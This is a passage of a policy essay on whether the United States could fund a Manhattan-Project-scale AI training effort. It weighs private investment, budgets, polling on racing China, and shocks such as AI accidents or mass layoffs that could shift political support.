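The run would need 7.4 GW of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could supply it from gas plants already planned for 2027, using the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first. The problems they mention include a war over Taiwan, which could cut off the chips, and the time developers would need for smaller test runs before attempting one this large.

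They also assume ample political support, so their estimate shows what the country could build if voters and Congress agreed. It is not evidence that they would agree.

### Companies spent the money first

Private companies have already passed the project's budget. Goldman Sachs estimates that American AI investment will be $581 billion in 2026, more than twice the $244 billion a year that Berg and Ho allowed for the project. Its estimates for 2026 and 2027 total roughly $1.4 trillion, about twice the project's cost over all three years.

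But companies have not spent that money on a single huge training run. If the project's hardware lasted four years, a 100-day run would use up about $40 billion of its value, whereas the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions. Companies divide their chips among many developers, experiments and customers. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling those chips would by itself bring larger runs forward by about a year.

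A national project could therefore go ahead without raising AI's share of GDP. The government would have to persuade or compel companies to lend their chips, and AI services might be slower or unavailable for 100 days. That would cause a different kind of opposition than a new tax would, and polls about AI spending provide little evidence about it.

The project would also gain less time than Berg and Ho expected. They thought it would put training about two years ahead of trend. If the largest training run has kept growing fivefold a year since early 2025, it will reach about 4 × 10²⁸ operations by the end of 2027 without the project. The project's run would be five times larger, which would put it one year ahead of trend.

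*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts against events up to May 2026 and found that most of those about technology and infrastructure were holding up, but most of the political ones were not.

| Aschenbrenner's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|
| World AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026 | About $1 trillion, by Goldman Sachs' estimate |
| Congress appropriates trillions for AI | Nothing close to it by May 2026 |
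| Leading labs merge into a national effort | No merger by May 2026 |
| Washington tightens export controls on AI chips | Loosened in 2025 |

Investors supplied more money than he expected, without a national emergency, while Congress has so far supplied less. Some of his deadlines run to 2028, so he could still be right about Congress, but it has less reason to supply the money now that investors have.

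### What rivalry has done to budgets

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's program of AI for science, with an order that called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The program relies on national laboratories and federal supercomputers, and Pham complains that it has no way to draw on the private sector's scale. The largest relevant appropriation is still the CHIPS Act of 2022, with $39 billion for chip plants and $11 billion for research. Spread over five years, the total is about 0.03 percent of GDP a year.

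Aschenbrenner's idea that Chinese espionage would set off a national project was partially tested in late October 2026, when The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset close to Nvidia's chief executive. Members of both parties responded by seeking investigations and stricter export controls in the annual defense bill, according to Lau and colleagues. The case concerned chip sales rather than stolen models, so theft from a lab might have a stronger effect. Still, legislators alarmed about China first tried to hold it back, which costs much less than outspending it.

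The defense budget shows how much more a president will ask for in the name of security. In April 2026 Trump proposed raising defense funding from about $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion. *Trump just raised the $39 trillion national debt* (Lichtenberg 2026) reports that economists compared the increase to the mobilization for the Second World War. The increase equals about 1.5 percent of GDP, a little less than companies invest in AI in the United States. Trump wanted Congress to pass $350 billion of the total through reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority in the Senate.

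This was only a request, and it came a month into an unpopular war with Iran, so it is weak evidence of what rivalry with China alone could justify. The request also covered the armed forces as a whole. If AI received a tenth of the increase, that would be $50 billion, or 0.15 percent of GDP.

The request also forced the president to talk about what the money would replace. He said a country fighting wars couldn't also take care of day care, Medicaid and Medicare, and his budget cut other programs by $73 billion. A publicly funded AI project would raise the same question. Aschenbrenner suggests AI investment of $1 trillion a year is plausible. If the government borrowed that much, this year's deficit of about $2.1 trillion would grow by nearly half. According to Axios, the government spent $963 billion on interest in the first ten months of the fiscal year, and the Congressional Budget Office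 already expects debt held by the public to reach 120 percent of GDP by 2036. The government could still borrow more in an emergency, as it did in 2020, but the project's supporters in Congress would have to defend the cost.

Rivalry can raise the political limit by weakening regulation. Emile Ayoub, a lawyer quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), says leading AI companies argue that too much regulation endangers national security. If legislators agree, they can leave private spending alone without asking taxpayers for money.

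### Do Americans want to race?

When pollsters ask Americans to choose between caution and speed, they usually choose caution by a wide margin. In a July 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, three-quarters of voters, with no difference between the parties, preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The poll is included in *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It*, a collection compiled by Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter rules.

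The wording favored the careful side by describing caution as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which gave voters worried about China a reason to choose either answer. But other pollsters have found similar majorities. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters favored a careful approach. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, found that only 5 percent of adults wanted AI developed as quickly as possible.

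Competing with China ranked low among the goals for AI policy in AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, but mentioning it can still change answers about money. Among people with an opinion, 64 percent wanted more federal investment in AI when TIPP asked about staying competitive with China, but only 33 percent did when the Chicago Council asked a neutral question. The polls differed in other ways too, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from mentioning China. A randomized experiment would measure that effect by asking half of one sample a question that mentions China and the other half the same question without it, while showing both halves the cost to their household. Even a large effect might not last, since supporting more investment in a survey doesn't commit anyone to paying for it.

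### Shocks that could lower the limit

The argument from rivalry counts the danger of losing the race but leaves out any danger that comes from running it. Suppose extra spending costs x percent of a year's GDP. It lowers the chance that China takes the lead by Δp, and a Chinese lead would cost the country L. If it also raises the chance of an AI catastrophe by Δq, and the catastrophe would cost A, the spending is worthwhile when

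Δp × L − Δq × A ≥ x.

If a Chinese lead would cost half of one year's GDP, spending 1 percent of GDP to prevent it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance by at least 2 percentage points. A small increase in extinction risk, Δq, can cancel that gain. At the official value of a life, about 180 years of average consumption, an increase of 0.01 percentage points would be equivalent to losing 1.8 percent of a year's consumption, or about 1.2 percent of GDP. Aschenbrenner argues that a comfortable lead would lower Δq by leaving time for safety work, but that depends on the leader slowing down when it needs to.

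This calculation helps explain why one event could move opinion in either direction, even though voters don't do it themselves. If AI helped someone make a biological weapon, Aschenbrenner would expect the country to unite behind a national project, but people could also conclude that nobody should build such systems. Their reaction would probably depend heavily on whose AI it was. A Chinese attack would make the argument from rivalry more convincing, whereas an accident at an American lab would make the lab look like the threat. There is no direct evidence for any of these forecasts, because no AI disaster has yet tested them.

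Nuclear power is an imperfect comparison. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, regulators imposed stricter rules that made reactors under construction more expensive. But utilities had already nearly stopped ordering reactors, because costs had risen and demand for electricity had slowed. An AI accident would likewise do more damage to a boom if investors already doubted it.

Mass layoffs would probably lower the limit too, and aid to the laid-off workers would compete with AI for public money. If 5 million people lost their jobs and the government paid each of them $40,000 for a year, it would cost $200 billion, not much less than a year of spending on Berg and Ho's project. In a March 2026 Ipsos poll that Public Citizen cites, almost three-quarters of Americans already wanted the government to act to prevent job losses from AI. It is unknown whether they would try to stop AI investment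 or just tax it. If AI also made the economy grow quickly, the government could afford to compensate workers, and the boom might continue with higher taxes.

Warnings of catastrophe have had much less effect on law than on public opinion. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64 percent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe. More than a year later, Congress has not imposed one. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) says the danger from AI systems that do AI research is urgent enough for Congress to act decisively, starting with a special committee. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own authority.

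The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* argues that only something very big, such as a government breakup of the large technology companies, would be likely to prevent a dramatic increase in AI investment. The slow response to warnings fits that view. But a visible disaster could lead to restrictions much sooner than a warning. Some officials can impose restrictions without new legislation, as the Texas permit pause showed, and investors could sell AI companies' shares the same day. A president could also order that AI projects get priority for equipment, but a project costing trillions would have to wait for Congress. Even if a frightening event eventually raised public spending on AI, private spending might fall first.
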